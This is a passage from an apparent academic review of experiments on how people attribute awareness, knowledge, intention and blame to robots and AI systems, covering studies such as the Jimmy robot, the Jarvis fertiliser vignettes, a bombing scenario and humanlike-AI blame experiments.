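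The aversion persisted in stories that ended well, so it did not depend on the machine getting things wrong. But these analyses have the same weakness as the mediation analysis by Lima and colleagues, which is that people may rate a machine's mind lower because they dislike the idea of it deciding. Bigman and Gray ran a better test by making a machine seem more capable of feeling. Contrary to the theory, people did not become more willing to let it decide. They did become more willing when the researchers made its superior expertise very obvious or limited it to advising a human. A defender of the theory could reply that even a machine that seems to feel something seems to feel much less than a doctor does, but the experiment gives no evidence that a lack of feeling causes the aversion.

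The parole study measured agency by asking whether the computer had foresight and could think things through, which is close to asking whether it could be aware of consequences. The computer averaged 2.73 for agency, 43% of the way up the scale, whereas the machines in the study by Lima and colleagues were 18% of the way up for awareness. The figures come from different questions and machines, but they suggest that people can credit a machine with some ability to think ahead and still doubt that it was aware of a particular offence.

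### Seeing red without feeling pain

People may deny that machines are aware because they think machines have no subjective experience. This explanation assumes that ordinary people have a concept of subjective experience, a claim philosophers have disputed since 2008.

In *Intuitions about consciousness*, Knobe and Prinz (2008) found that people will say that a corporation intends or believes something, but not that it feels anything. They proposed that people judge whether a thing can have intentions by what it does, but also consider its physical makeup when judging whether it can feel. A robot's metal body would then count against its having feelings, however well it behaved. Knobe later wrote in Scientific American that people gave the same pattern of answers about Google and God. He added that nobody had a theory of why people credit some things with many mental states but no feelings.

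Sytsma and Machery objected that a corporation also functions and behaves differently from an individual, so the difference in participants' judgments may have nothing to do with bodies. *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (Wyrwa, 2022) reports that Knobe and Prinz had not properly balanced the sentences that participants judged, and that the difference disappeared in later studies with balanced sentences.

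In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, Sytsma and Machery (2009) asked participants about a simple robot called Jimmy. In one story, Jimmy picks out a red box from boxes of several colours and puts it in front of a door. In another, the red box gives Jimmy an electric shock, and Jimmy does not try to move it again. Participants rated whether Jimmy saw red or felt pain on a scale from "clearly no" to "clearly yes". Philosophers regard both states as standard examples of subjective experience, and the philosophers in the study denied both to Jimmy. Other participants accepted that Jimmy saw red but denied that Jimmy felt pain.

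Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not share philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, because if they did, they would treat seeing red and feeling pain alike. The researchers proposed that people instead distinguish states that feel good or bad, such as pain, from states that do not, such as seeing red. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma later preferred the explanation that people think of redness as being in a red object, such as a box, and pain as being in an injured body. They therefore think a robot can detect redness but has no pain to detect.

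Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols suspected that participants said the robot Jimmy "saw" red only because they had no other way to say that it processed the colour. So they gave participants a list of statements, including that Jimmy "detected", "located" or "identified" the target, which was now green. Only 28% chose "Jimmy saw green". But only 57% of those who read about Timmy, an ordinary student, said that he saw green, and only half said that he detected it. As Sytsma noted, something about the list must have discouraged people from choosing those answers.

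Sytsma changed the list of statements step by step over four studies. In a close repeat of the original with a blue target, 42% said that Jimmy "saw blue". The share rose to just over half when he changed this to "saw the blue box", to match the other statements, and rose again when he put that statement first. When he also removed "detected", a clear majority said that Jimmy saw the box, although they could have chosen "located" or "identified" instead. The finding on seeing therefore looks solid. According to Wyrwa, an independent replication project confirmed the contrast with philosophers. *No Problem* (Sytsma and Ozdemir, 2019) extended the study across cultures, and its participants even accepted that the robot was "experiencing red" while resisting "experiencing pain".

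It is less clear that the finding shows what people mean by experience. Wyrwa argues that two states are too few to tell whether people have a general concept of it. Researchers would need to ask about more experiences, such as smells, emotions, thoughts and mental images, and about mental processes that involve no experience. People might also deny that a robot feels pain because of their beliefs about robots, whatever their concept of experience.

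Fiala, Arico and Nichols distinguish fast reactions from slow ones. If something has a face, responds to people or moves in a distinctive way, people quickly classify it as an agent and feel inclined to credit it with all kinds of mental states, including pain. They can then override this inclination by reflecting, for example when they recall that robots have no feelings. Sytsma accepts that this could be true of fast judgements, but reports that people who had reason to reflect still said that the robot Jimmy saw the blue box. The theory implies that people would rate a machine as more aware under time pressure than they would with time to think, if it showed some of these cues. Lima and colleagues collected unhurried answers about machines whose appearance they did not describe.

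These findings suggest that people would readily say a delivery robot saw the pedestrian it hit. They may be much less willing to say it was aware of the consequences, because these include the pedestrian's pain. A person who believes a robot cannot feel pain might also doubt that it could understand what pain means to someone else. Nobody seems to have tested this, but researchers could compare awareness ratings for a robot that causes pain with ratings for one that causes only financial loss.

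### When people think of machines in human terms

Whether people see a mind in a machine may depend as much on the person as on the machine. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism in 2007. The first factor is knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge as a first guess about unfamiliar things and adjust it if they know better. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes human mental life as the most accessible reference point when a situation is ambiguous. The theory's other two factors are motives. People have more reason to imagine what something wants when they need to predict or control it, and more reason to find company in a machine when they lack it.

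Experiments support both motives. In 2008 Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people were more likely to describe gadgets in human terms, including an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner. In 2010 Waytz and colleagues found that people were also more likely to do this when a gadget's description made it sound unpredictable.

The three-factor theory predicts that people will anthropomorphize a machine in a short written story very little, because it often has no face or voice, the reader will never have to deal with it, and it offers no company. The theory therefore predicts low awareness ratings in the studies of offences, and higher ones for a talkative robot that somebody lives with. An accident might raise the ratings slightly, because people want to make sense of unexpected events.

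The theory's main weakness is that it deals with how human a thing seems overall, so it does not explain why people would grant a robot sight but not pain, or far more responsibility than awareness. The process may also work differently across cultures. Freire and colleagues describe research by Spatola and colleagues in which East Asian participants who believed more strongly that objects can have spirits also attributed more thinking to robots, but not more emotion. Western participants who held this belief more strongly attributed more emotion to robots, but not more thinking.

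Another objection is that people who say a gadget has a mind of its own may be speaking figuratively. Waytz and colleagues addressed this with brain scans and found that unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in a region that people also use when they think about other people's minds. This suggests that the participants were not speaking only figuratively, but it does not show that they believed the gadgets were aware.

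### Acting as if, and playing along

Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. People taking the physical stance apply the laws of physics, those taking the design stance assume the thing will work as designed, and those taking the intentional stance treat it as having beliefs and desires. The first two are impractical against a chess computer. It is much easier to think "it wants my queen" and move the queen, and a player can do this while being certain that nothing in the computer is aware of the game.

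People easily talk this way. Freire and colleagues cite a classic experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and a circle. The viewers described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape, though presumably hardly any of them believed that a triangle was afraid. Language encourages the habit, because a verb such as "say" makes its subject sound like a speaker. Dennett went further and argued that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a thing's behavior, there is no deeper fact about whether it really has beliefs. But belief in this sense does not require experience, so even someone who agrees with him can deny that the chess computer is aware.

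If people judge machines from the intentional stance, they should use words such as "wanted" and "knew" more readily than they agree that the machine was aware. This fits the experiment by Maninger and Shank, in which participants called many of the machines' acts intentional. The intentional stance also works best when a thing behaves sensibly. When a chess computer freezes, the player stops asking what it wants and looks for a fault. A harmful error by a robot could prompt the same switch, so that people see less of a mind in it just when researchers ask about its awareness. This is a guess, because the studies of offences did not measure perceived awareness before and after the harm.

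The intentional stance is hard to test as an explanation because it can accommodate almost any result. Its proponents can say that people who agree the robot knew were speaking figuratively and that those who deny it were speaking literally. To test the theory, researchers need a way to tell literal from figurative uses of "knew", and some are now trying to do this in experiments.

Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer offer a different account of the same double attitude in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023). They argue that people understand a social robot much as they understand a puppet or an actor in a play. A theatre audience can follow Hamlet's plans and pity him while knowing that he is played by an actor. Similarly, a person can greet a robot, answer its questions and be offended by its remarks while knowing that it is a machine depicting a character.

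On this view, the question "Was the robot aware of what it did?" has two correct answers. The character the robot portrays may have been aware, as Hamlet is aware of killing Polonius, but the machine was not. Participants in a study of blame are more likely to be thinking of the machine, so they should rate its awareness low. They should assign responsibility to the people on whose behalf the robot acts, just as an audience would blame a ventriloquist for the dummy's insult.

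Clark and Fischer supported their account mainly with analysis and examples rather than experiments, and it drew many published replies. Bertram Malle and Xuan Zhao objected that they conflated the claim that robots are merely depictions with the claim that people think of them as depictions. Only the second claim concerns psychology, and people could be mistaken about the first. Nathan Caruana and Emily Cross argued that experiments already show some people treating robots as social agents in their own right, and that more people will do so as robots become more autonomous. Clark and Fischer can reply that an absorbed audience also behaves as if a character were real, so behaviour alone cannot show whether people see a robot as an agent or as a depiction of one.

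The responsibility ratings are a bigger problem for the theory. Participants in Lima and colleagues' study held machines nearly as responsible as their manufacturers, although nobody holds a dummy nearly as responsible as the ventriloquist. Many of those machines were also AI programs with no body, and it is hard to see what a program that recommends a treatment would depict.

### "It was only programmed"

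Ordinary people often give a simpler reason for their own judgements. In the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, participants described AI systems as programmed and therefore as acting unintentionally. They seem to think that a programmed machine follows instructions without needing to understand them.

Other findings fit this explanation. The participants who told Weisman and colleagues that robots can see also said that robots lack free will, and ratings of free will correlated with ratings of hunger and pain. The researchers suggest that people associate free will with the way living things start moving by themselves. In the experiment by Maninger and Shank, participants doubted that machines could have changed what happened, and this doubt best predicted how little they blamed the machines.

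Being programmed might explain why people blame machines less without explaining why they think machines are unaware, because someone can lack freedom and still be aware. A passenger on a runaway train, for example, knows what is about to happen but can't prevent it. A possible reply is that people see the program as a substitute for understanding, since a robot doesn't need to understand why it does something if its instructions already determine what it will do.

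The theory that people withhold awareness from machines because they imagine them following a list of instructions also rests on an old view of computers. Bigman and Gray point out that machines that learn from data can behave in ways their programmers did not expect. If the theory is right, people should see more awareness in a machine after hearing that nobody wrote the rules it followed. The study by Lima and colleagues comes closest to testing this. It found slightly higher awareness ratings for autonomous machines, but a machine can act without supervision and still follow fixed instructions. A direct test would keep the machine's behaviour the same and vary only whether engineers had written its rules or it had learned them.

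People may also have a motive for denying that a machine was aware. A hospital might escape some of the blame by saying that its software knew what it was doing, so patients have a reason to insist that it didn't. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) cites research by Joo (2024) that links seeing a mind in AI to shifting responsibility for wrongdoing onto it. Ladak and colleagues warn that blaming AI systems may deflect responsibility from their developers. Neither point shows that people deny awareness to prevent this shift in blame.

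Supervised machines partly test whether people withhold awareness from machines to keep humans answerable, because there is an obvious person to hold to account. Lima and colleagues found lower awareness ratings for supervised machines, which fits this motive. But supervised humans also got lower ratings, so a general belief that supervised agents have less control explains the result just as well. Many people also wanted to punish the machine, which is odd if they were determined to keep humans answerable.

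No experiment seems to have tested directly whether people deny that machines are aware in order to keep companies from escaping blame. Researchers could tell some participants that a court has already held the company fully liable, and tell others that the company will escape liability if the machine is blamed. If this motive matters, the second group should rate the machine as less aware, even though it did the same thing in both stories.

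### Predictions

| Explanation | What it predicts about a machine's awareness | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions (Gray and colleagues) | Lower than its capacity to plan, higher than its capacity to feel | Good evidence for the two scales, but awareness fits neither; experiments by Bigman and Gray gave mixed results |
| Physical make-up (Knobe and Prinz) | Low if awareness implies feeling, however well the machine behaves | Later studies did not reproduce the key difference |
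| Seeing without pain (Sytsma and Machery) | High for what it detects, low for the suffering it causes | Replicated for seeing and pain; untested for awareness of harm |
| Three-factor theory | Higher if the machine is humanlike or unpredictable, or the person is lonely | Experiments support both motives, mostly with gadgets |
| Intentional stance | People say "it knew" but deny that it was aware | Needs a test of whether "knew" is literal |
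| Depiction | High for the character, low for the machine | No direct test |
| Programming | Higher if the machine learned its own rules | Participants give this reason, but no direct test |
| Keeping humans answerable | Lower if a person might otherwise escape blame | No direct test |

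## When the story says what the machine knew

In the studies of offences, participants had to decide for themselves whether the machine knew what it was doing. Other researchers have written the answer into the story. Their experiments test whether people accept that the machine knew, and whether they then blame it as they would blame a person with the same knowledge.

### Jarvis and the fertiliser

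Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, recruited 614 US participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 513 of them, after removing those who failed an attention check or answered in under 15 seconds. Participants read about Shill & Co., a farming company that leaves its potato fields to Jarvis. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield, and the fertiliser pollutes the local groundwater. The researchers varied three details:

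- Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions.
- Participants read either "Jarvis knows this" or "Jarvis does not know this".
- In one ending, a dry season left the fertiliser undiluted and many people suffered serious health consequences. In the other, heavy rain diluted it and nobody fell ill.

This makes 12 versions, with about 43 readers each. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater and that he wanted to. In their preprint, Stuart and Kneer predicted that people would blame the human most and the robot least, because they would hesitate to accept that a robot knew.

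Participants mostly accepted what they had read. Average agreement that Jarvis knew was above the midpoint when the story said he knew and below it when the story said he didn't, for the human, the company and the robot alike. What the story said about his knowledge accounted for about 57% of the variation in the knowledge ratings, whereas the type of agent accounted for about 1%, which was not statistically significant. Even if that 1% came entirely from lower ratings for the robot, its ratings would have been only about 0.2 standard deviations below those of the other two, according to a rough calculation from the published statistics. When Lima and colleagues left participants to judge awareness for themselves, the gap between machines and humans was about 1.5 standard deviations.

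Blame depended mainly on whether the agent knew about the pollution. By the same kind of calculation, participants blamed knowing agents roughly one standard deviation more than unknowing ones, and the robot about 0.4 standard deviations less than the human or the company. That second difference is less than half the gap in blame that Maninger and Shank found with stories that mostly didn't specify the machine's state of mind. Participants judged the action about equally wrong whoever did it.

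Participants tended to reject the idea that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater, even when he knew he would. They treated him like the dentist who knows the treatment will hurt. But they were more inclined to think he wanted the pollution when he knew he would cause it, and this was equally true of the robot and the human. The preprint also lists a question about whether Jarvis polluted the groundwater intentionally, but the published article leaves it out.

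### Did people mean that the robot really knew?

People who agree that a robot "knew" something may be speaking figuratively. Stuart and Kneer suspected that the intentional stance leads people from treating a robot as if it had beliefs to blaming it. In the moderate version of this hypothesis, people would take back the claim that the robot knew if prompted to think about it, while in the strong version they have come to believe that it did.

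To find out which version was right, the researchers showed participants the story again and asked them to rate their agreement with four sentences, all on one screen. The sentences stated that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. Someone who had been speaking figuratively about the robot should have preferred the quotation marks or "had information" to plain "knew" for the robot but not for the human.

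Participants did not draw this distinction. Their ratings differed slightly between the four sentences, but no more for the robot than for the human or the company (p = 0.39). Stuart and Kneer take this as support for the strong version.

The test is weaker than it looks because participants rated every sentence without having to choose between them. Someone who thinks the robot literally knew should agree with both sentences, since anyone who knows something also has information about it. But someone who thinks the robot only stored data could also agree with both by taking "knew" loosely.

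The quotation marks probably did not work as intended either. Putting "knew" in quotation marks implies that the employee didn't really know about the pollution. Participants who read the marks that way should have rated this sentence lower when the human did know. But across all participants, ratings of the two versions of "knew" correlated at 0.97. Part of that correlation arises because half the participants had read that Jarvis knew and half that he didn't, but it would still be about 0.9 within each half. The survey printed the key words in bold, so some people may have taken the quotation marks for extra emphasis.

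Participants may also have been reporting what was true in the story. Someone reading a novel about a talking cat will agree that the cat knew where the key was, without believing that real cats know such things. In the preprint, Stuart and Kneer discuss a similar argument by Schmetkamp (2020), that people understand artificial agents as they understand fictional characters. They reply that participants could have switched to more cautious wording and did not. But a reader has no reason to be cautious about the cat, because in the novel it does know. Those who think people treat robots as depictions of characters can make the same point.

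Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, discusses Dennett's view that people predict and explain a robot's behaviour in the same way whether or not they believe that the mental states they attribute to it exist. Two people could therefore give a robot identical ratings while disagreeing about whether it knows anything. Researchers would have to ask about that belief separately to tell them apart. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, adds that questionnaires asking people to choose between mental and non-mental descriptions of a robot capture only one aspect of the intentional stance.

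Stuart and Kneer's result counts against the idea that people say a robot "knew" only because they lack a better phrase, since participants were offered better phrases and didn't favour them. The result does not rule out that people use the word figuratively.

### Less blame when harm occurred

Stuart and Kneer were surprised to find that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, a pattern they call the inverse outcome effect. By contrast, when the human or the company had not known about the pollution, participants blamed them more if it did harm, and when they had known, the outcome made no significant difference.

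Knowledge ratings followed the same pattern, but more weakly. Among participants who had read that the robot knew, those whose story ended in illness agreed somewhat less that it did (p = 0.053). They also attributed less knowledge to the robot than to the human, a difference that was absent when it rained.

The preprint gives three hypotheses about the effect on blame:

1. People want to make sure that somebody answers for the harm. When a robot causes it, they play down the robot's guilt so that the search for a responsible human continues. If nobody has been hurt, they have less need to do this and can blame the robot freely.
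2. People blame others to teach them to behave differently. After a near miss, they want the robot to be more careful. After real harm, they skip the robot and address the human whose behaviour they see as the real cause.
3. People blame others to make an example of them. Publicly unplugging a guilty robot would not deter other robots, so people look for a human whose punishment might deter other humans.

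The published article keeps only the first explanation. As Stuart and Kneer acknowledge, the third doesn't explain why people blame the robot so much when nothing bad happens. The first is the most interesting because it implies that people adjust their view of what a machine knew to keep humans answerable. But Stuart and Kneer did not ask how much blame Shill & Co. deserved, so they could not check whether the blame taken off the robot shifted to anyone else.

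The robot used the same fertiliser in both endings and only the weather differed, so the lower knowledge ratings probably don't mean that people drop the intentional stance when a machine malfunctions.

The effect may not be reliable. The difference in blame between the two endings was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078). Together the two results are more convincing than either alone (p is about 0.01), but nobody had predicted them. In a further experiment with a similar story, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Kneer and Stuart, 2021) found no significant effect of the outcome on blame for the robot (p = 0.42). About 170 people read each ending, compared with about 90 for each robot ending in the first experiment, so an effect of the original size would very probably have shown up. The outcome made no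 clear difference to blame for the company either (p = 0.057).

If the effect is real, it could matter to developers who want robots to learn from what people say to them. Stuart and Kneer warn that a robot blamed less for doing harm than for narrowly avoiding it could learn to prefer the more dangerous option.

### Aware of a 20% risk

Kneer and Stuart designed the further experiment to study recklessness, which means knowingly running a serious risk. Jarvis was a robot in every version. It was aware of a 20% probability that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater, and used it anyway. The 347 participants read about one of three robots:

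- The simplest had concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but not "pollution" or "human health". It could interact with people only in limited ways and had no theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others think and feel.
- The second had the missing concepts. It could also use language, form hypotheses about people's mental states and test them.
- The third had all of this and something like emotions. It learned "distress", for example, by associating it with a low battery or an overheating motor.

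Participants then rated how far they agreed that Jarvis knew the fertiliser would put people's health at risk. On average, they disagreed when Jarvis was the simplest robot and agreed when it was either of the other two. The robot's sophistication accounted for about 35% of the variation in these ratings and 13% of the variation in blame, with the simplest robot again scoring by far the lowest. As in the first experiment, the type of agent hardly affected how wrong people thought the action was.

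So calling a robot "aware" in a story does not convince people that it knows something unless the rest of its description makes that plausible. But the participants may not have been contradicting the story. They read that the simplest robot was aware of possible pollution, while the question was about people's health, a concept the robot lacked. It could have known about the pollution without understanding health. This fits the idea that machines scored low for awareness in the study by Lima and colleagues because people doubted that the machines understood what their offences meant for the victims.

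Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a machine once it has a theory of mind. Their design can't show this, because the second robot gained the concepts, the language and the theory of mind all at once, and the concepts alone might have been enough. The third robot's quasi-emotions made no difference to its knowledge or blame ratings. This is some evidence against the idea that people think a machine must be able to suffer to know that it is harming someone. However, participants who read that a robot understands human health and minds may have thought emotions would add little.

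The researchers also report that people partly excuse a company that uses a more sophisticated robot. When Jarvis was more sophisticated, participants judged Shill & Co. less reckless and its decision to use the robot less wrong. The difference in blame was small and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), so the evidence that blame moves from the company to the robot is weak.

### A war crime in three countries

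In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested whether people outside the United States also hold a machine responsible for a deliberate act. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in which an autonomous aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers with full knowledge of the likely consequences. Sparrow thought people would be reluctant to hold the machine morally responsible.

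The experiment had 307 participants: 103 in the US, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths. They rated causal responsibility before moral responsibility, which should have discouraged them from calling EMEX2 morally responsible just because it dropped the bomb.

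Participants in all three countries judged the bombing about equally wrong whoever the pilot was. They held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods, by 0.62 standard deviations in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. The variation between countries could be due to chance (p = 0.088). But EMEX2's average responsibility rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany, and in Japan it did not differ significantly from the midpoint.

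Participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was a machine. In the US and Germany, they clearly held him responsible for the AI system's crime but not for the human pilot's. The average responsibility for pilot and general together stayed about the same, so people seem to have shifted some responsibility from the pilot to the general. This resembles the first hypothesis about the inverse outcome effect, in which people look beyond the machine for a human who can answer for the harm.

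Kneer and Christen did not ask what participants thought the pilot knew. They suggest that people may overestimate what such systems can do and attribute guilty states of mind to them. Or people may blame a machine out of habit, because they have taken the intentional stance, without really thinking it has intentions or foresight. The results were similar in three countries, all rich, industrialised democracies, but this similarity cannot show which explanation is right.

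### Good and bad side effects

A story can make clear what an agent knew and still leave people to decide whether the agent acted intentionally. In Joshua Knobe's original 2003 experiment, 78 people in a Manhattan park read about a company chairman who approves a plan because it will make money, knowing that it will also affect the environment and saying he doesn't care about that. When the plan harmed the environment, 82% said he harmed it intentionally. When it helped, 77% said he did not help it intentionally, though his knowledge and indifference were the same in both stories. Philosophers call this difference the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

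In *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (2026), Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger difference: 90.5% called the side effect intentional in the harm story, compared with 7.5% in the help story. The effect may not be universal, since an Iranian experiment, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, tested 416 students on 16 scenarios and found it in none of them. Only 26 students judged each scenario, but a difference as large as the German one would have been obvious even in groups that small.

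Researchers disagree about the cause. Knobe thinks the everyday concept of intentional action is partly moral. Others think people infer attitudes in the chairman that the story doesn't mention, such as callousness. Robots help distinguish these explanations. If the concept is partly moral, the effect should extend to any agent that people think can act intentionally. If the effect depends on inferred attitudes, it should be weaker for a machine that people assume has none.

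The results for robots are mixed. *You Did That on Purpose!* reports the side-effect effect for a human and for an android, a robot made to look like a person, but not for a humanoid robot, which has a human shape but is recognisably a machine. This fits the second explanation a little better, since people may imagine attitudes more easily in something that looks human. But a mediation analysis in the same study found that none of the existing explanations accounted for the effect in the android. *The Group Knobe Effect* also reports a similar asymmetry for groups such as companies, which complicates the second explanation because groups don't look human.

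*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025), published in Scientific Reports, used seven experiments to examine how a story's description of an agent affects people's judgments of it. The first versions of the stories used mentalistic descriptions, which attribute states of mind to the agent. Participants who read these versions held both humans and robots more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. They also rated the human's action as more intentional when the consequences were bad, but they did not do this for the robot's action.

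The researchers then removed the wording about mental states and made the question about moral responsibility clearer. The asymmetry reversed. For both robots and humans, people saw more intention behind good consequences than bad ones, and gave more praise for the good ones than blame for the bad ones. The researchers suggest that people fall back on charitable explanations when a story does not mention a guilty state of mind. Because both the stories and the responsibility question changed, it is unclear how much of the reversal in praise and blame came from the stories' wording. The clearer responsibility question is less likely to explain the reversal in ratings of intention, because a separate question measured intention.

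If people give the benefit of the doubt when a story doesn't say what an agent knew, this could have lowered the earlier awareness ratings too. Even the human offenders in the study by Lima and colleagues scored well below the maximum, although most adults who commit such an offence would presumably understand the possible consequences. But the benefit of the doubt alone cannot explain why machines scored so much lower than humans, because the reversal applied to both humans and robots.

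### Stated and inferred knowledge

A person can consistently believe both that a robot deserves blame if it knew what it was doing and that robots hardly ever know what they are doing. Stuart and Kneer's participants read that Jarvis knew, so they were in effect answering a question about the first belief. Lima and colleagues' participants had to draw on the second. The high knowledge ratings in Stuart and Kneer's study therefore do not contradict the low awareness ratings in Lima and colleagues' study.

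Stuart and Kneer cite Banks (2020), which found a similar contrast with a single kind of machine. In established psychological tests of whether people attribute mental states to others, participants attributed them equally to robots and humans that behaved the same way. But when asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no.

Wording does not seem to explain the difference. Stuart and Kneer's participants agreed that the robot "was aware" about as readily as that it "knew", and the two ratings correlated at 0.91 among those who judged the robot. People will evidently call a machine "aware" when the story gives them grounds to.

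But other differences between the studies could matter. Jarvis has a human name, and the questions referred to the robot as "he". Readers were also told that Jarvis could make its own decisions. Knowing that a chemical will get into groundwater may seem easier for a machine than grasping the consequences of a medical or military offence.

A single experiment could separate these possibilities by giving people the same story about a human or a robot and changing only what it contains about knowledge. With the fertiliser story, it would need at least four versions:

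| Version | What participants would read | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing about what Jarvis knew | Measures the knowledge people infer |
| Technical | Jarvis had calculated a 90% probability of pollution | Gives the facts without mental terms |
| Stated | Jarvis knew that the fertiliser would cause pollution | Shows whether people accept the description |
| Denied | Jarvis did not know | Provides a baseline |

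Stuart and Kneer used only the last two versions, and Lima and colleagues used something close to the first. The technical version is the most important addition. The platform presented in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) could help with it. It shows a simulated robot doing the same thing each time, while a language model explains the behaviour in terms of mental states, goals or mechanisms.

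All participants would have to answer the same questions in the same order, including any general questions about machines, and rate causation separately from blame. They would also have to say whether Jarvis literally knew or only processed information. To check that participants understood this distinction, researchers could first ask them whether a thermostat literally knows that a room is cold.

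The experiment would not have to be very large. If the gap in awareness between humans and robots shrinks from 1.5 standard deviations in the silent version to 0.2 in the stated one, about 20 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the change. If the responsibility ratings in the study by Lima and colleagues are a fair guide to blame, the gap in blame seems to shrink only from around 0.85 to 0.4, so detecting that change would take about 170 people in each group.

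The technical version would be the most revealing. If describing the robot's calculation raised awareness ratings almost as much as the word "knew", people probably rated machines low in earlier studies because they didn't know what the machines had detected. An investigator who published a robot's sensor logs after an accident might then change many people's minds about whether the robot was aware. If only the word "knew" raised the ratings, participants in the fertiliser experiments were probably just accepting what they had read, and the logs would make little difference.

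## When the machine is made to seem more or less like a mind

People are rarely told what a machine knew. If a delivery robot knocks somebody over, onlookers have to judge from its face, voice, name and behavior, and designers choose most of these. Researchers have varied such details to test whether blame changes.

As in the mediation analyses, a correlation between perceived mind and blame can't show which one leads to the other. The two ratings can also be correlated because some people pick high numbers on every scale. Randomly assigning people to different descriptions of the same AI system avoids both problems, so a difference in blame too large to be chance must come from the description.

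The description may still affect blame by changing something other than perceived mind. A robot with a face might seem more capable than one without, or more independent of its operator, and people could blame it more for either reason.

### An algorithm with a dog

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used both methods. In the correlational study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's mind from 1 to 7. Three questions measured agency (whether the AI was aware of what was happening around it, could plan, and could make intentional decisions) and two measured experience (whether it could feel emotions and had a personality). Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government.

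The AI received only 7.8% on average, compared with 40.5% for the programmer and 34.8% for the company. But people who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share. Each extra point on the mind scale went with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 fewer for the company. Experience predicted the AI's share better than agency did (4.1 percentage points per scale point, compared with 1.0), which is awkward for the theory that responsibility depends mainly on perceived agency. (The article's figure for experience and the company's share repeats the figure for the AI, apparently by mistake, but the correlations show that the company's share fell as perceived experience rose.)

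Joo's first experiment used two of the stories, one about an AI system that put high-status staff first in line for COVID-19 vaccines and one about an AI system that censored important news. Some of the 163 participants read a plain version. Others read that the vaccine system was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who enjoyed hiking, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Human details of this kind, though irrelevant to who should get a vaccine first, raised the AI's average mind rating from 2.31 to 3.03 and its fault rating from 2.36 to 3.03, on scales from 1 to 7. Participants did not like or trust the humanlike AI any more than the plain one, or find it more threatening, so those feelings probably don't explain the result.

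In the second experiment, 101 participants read a story about a video service whose AI shows violent clips to a three-year-old. In the humanlike version, the AI was Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar. Participants assigned 10.2% of the responsibility to Tony and 5.8% to the nameless algorithm in the other version.

In both experiments the humanlike description increased blame by a little over a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The result for Tony is fragile, because Joo used a one-sided test (p = 0.04) and a two-sided test would have given about 0.085. Participants were also told that Tony had "situational awareness" and could make intentional decisions, so they didn't have to infer this from the guitar. The Tay experiment is better evidence that irrelevant human details are enough to increase blame.

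The experiments and the correlational study give similar estimates. If the description of Tony affected his share of the responsibility only by making him seem to have more of a mind, each point of perceived mind added about 5 percentage points to that share, compared with 3.8 in the correlational study. Both figures are imprecise, but their similarity makes it less likely that the correlation arose just because angry participants saw more malice.

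It is much less certain that a humanlike AI draws blame away from the company behind it. The company's share of the blame fell from 29.5% to 23.2% when the AI was Tony, but this was again significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.045), and Joo had not predicted whose share would fall. The shares also had to add up to 100%, so any increase in Tony's share had to reduce someone else's. In the Tay experiment, participants rated each party separately and rated the company slightly more at fault when the AI seemed human (6.04, compared with 5.63), a difference that could be due to chance. Giving software a personality might therefore lead people to blame the software more without blaming the company any less.

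Although the humanlike AI was described as having a dog and hobbies, people rated it only about half as much at fault as the programmer (3.03 versus 6.13). A study of mock jurors also found a weak link between how human a machine seemed and how much fault people found in it.

### The same robot, drawn differently

Joo's humanlike AI differed from the plain one in several ways at once. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) compared two robots that differed only in how they were drawn. Participants read about a runaway train that will kill four miners in a coal mine unless an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Some participants saw a drawing of a mechanical robot beside the story, and others saw a humanoid one. Other groups read about a human repairman or a stationary AI system instead.

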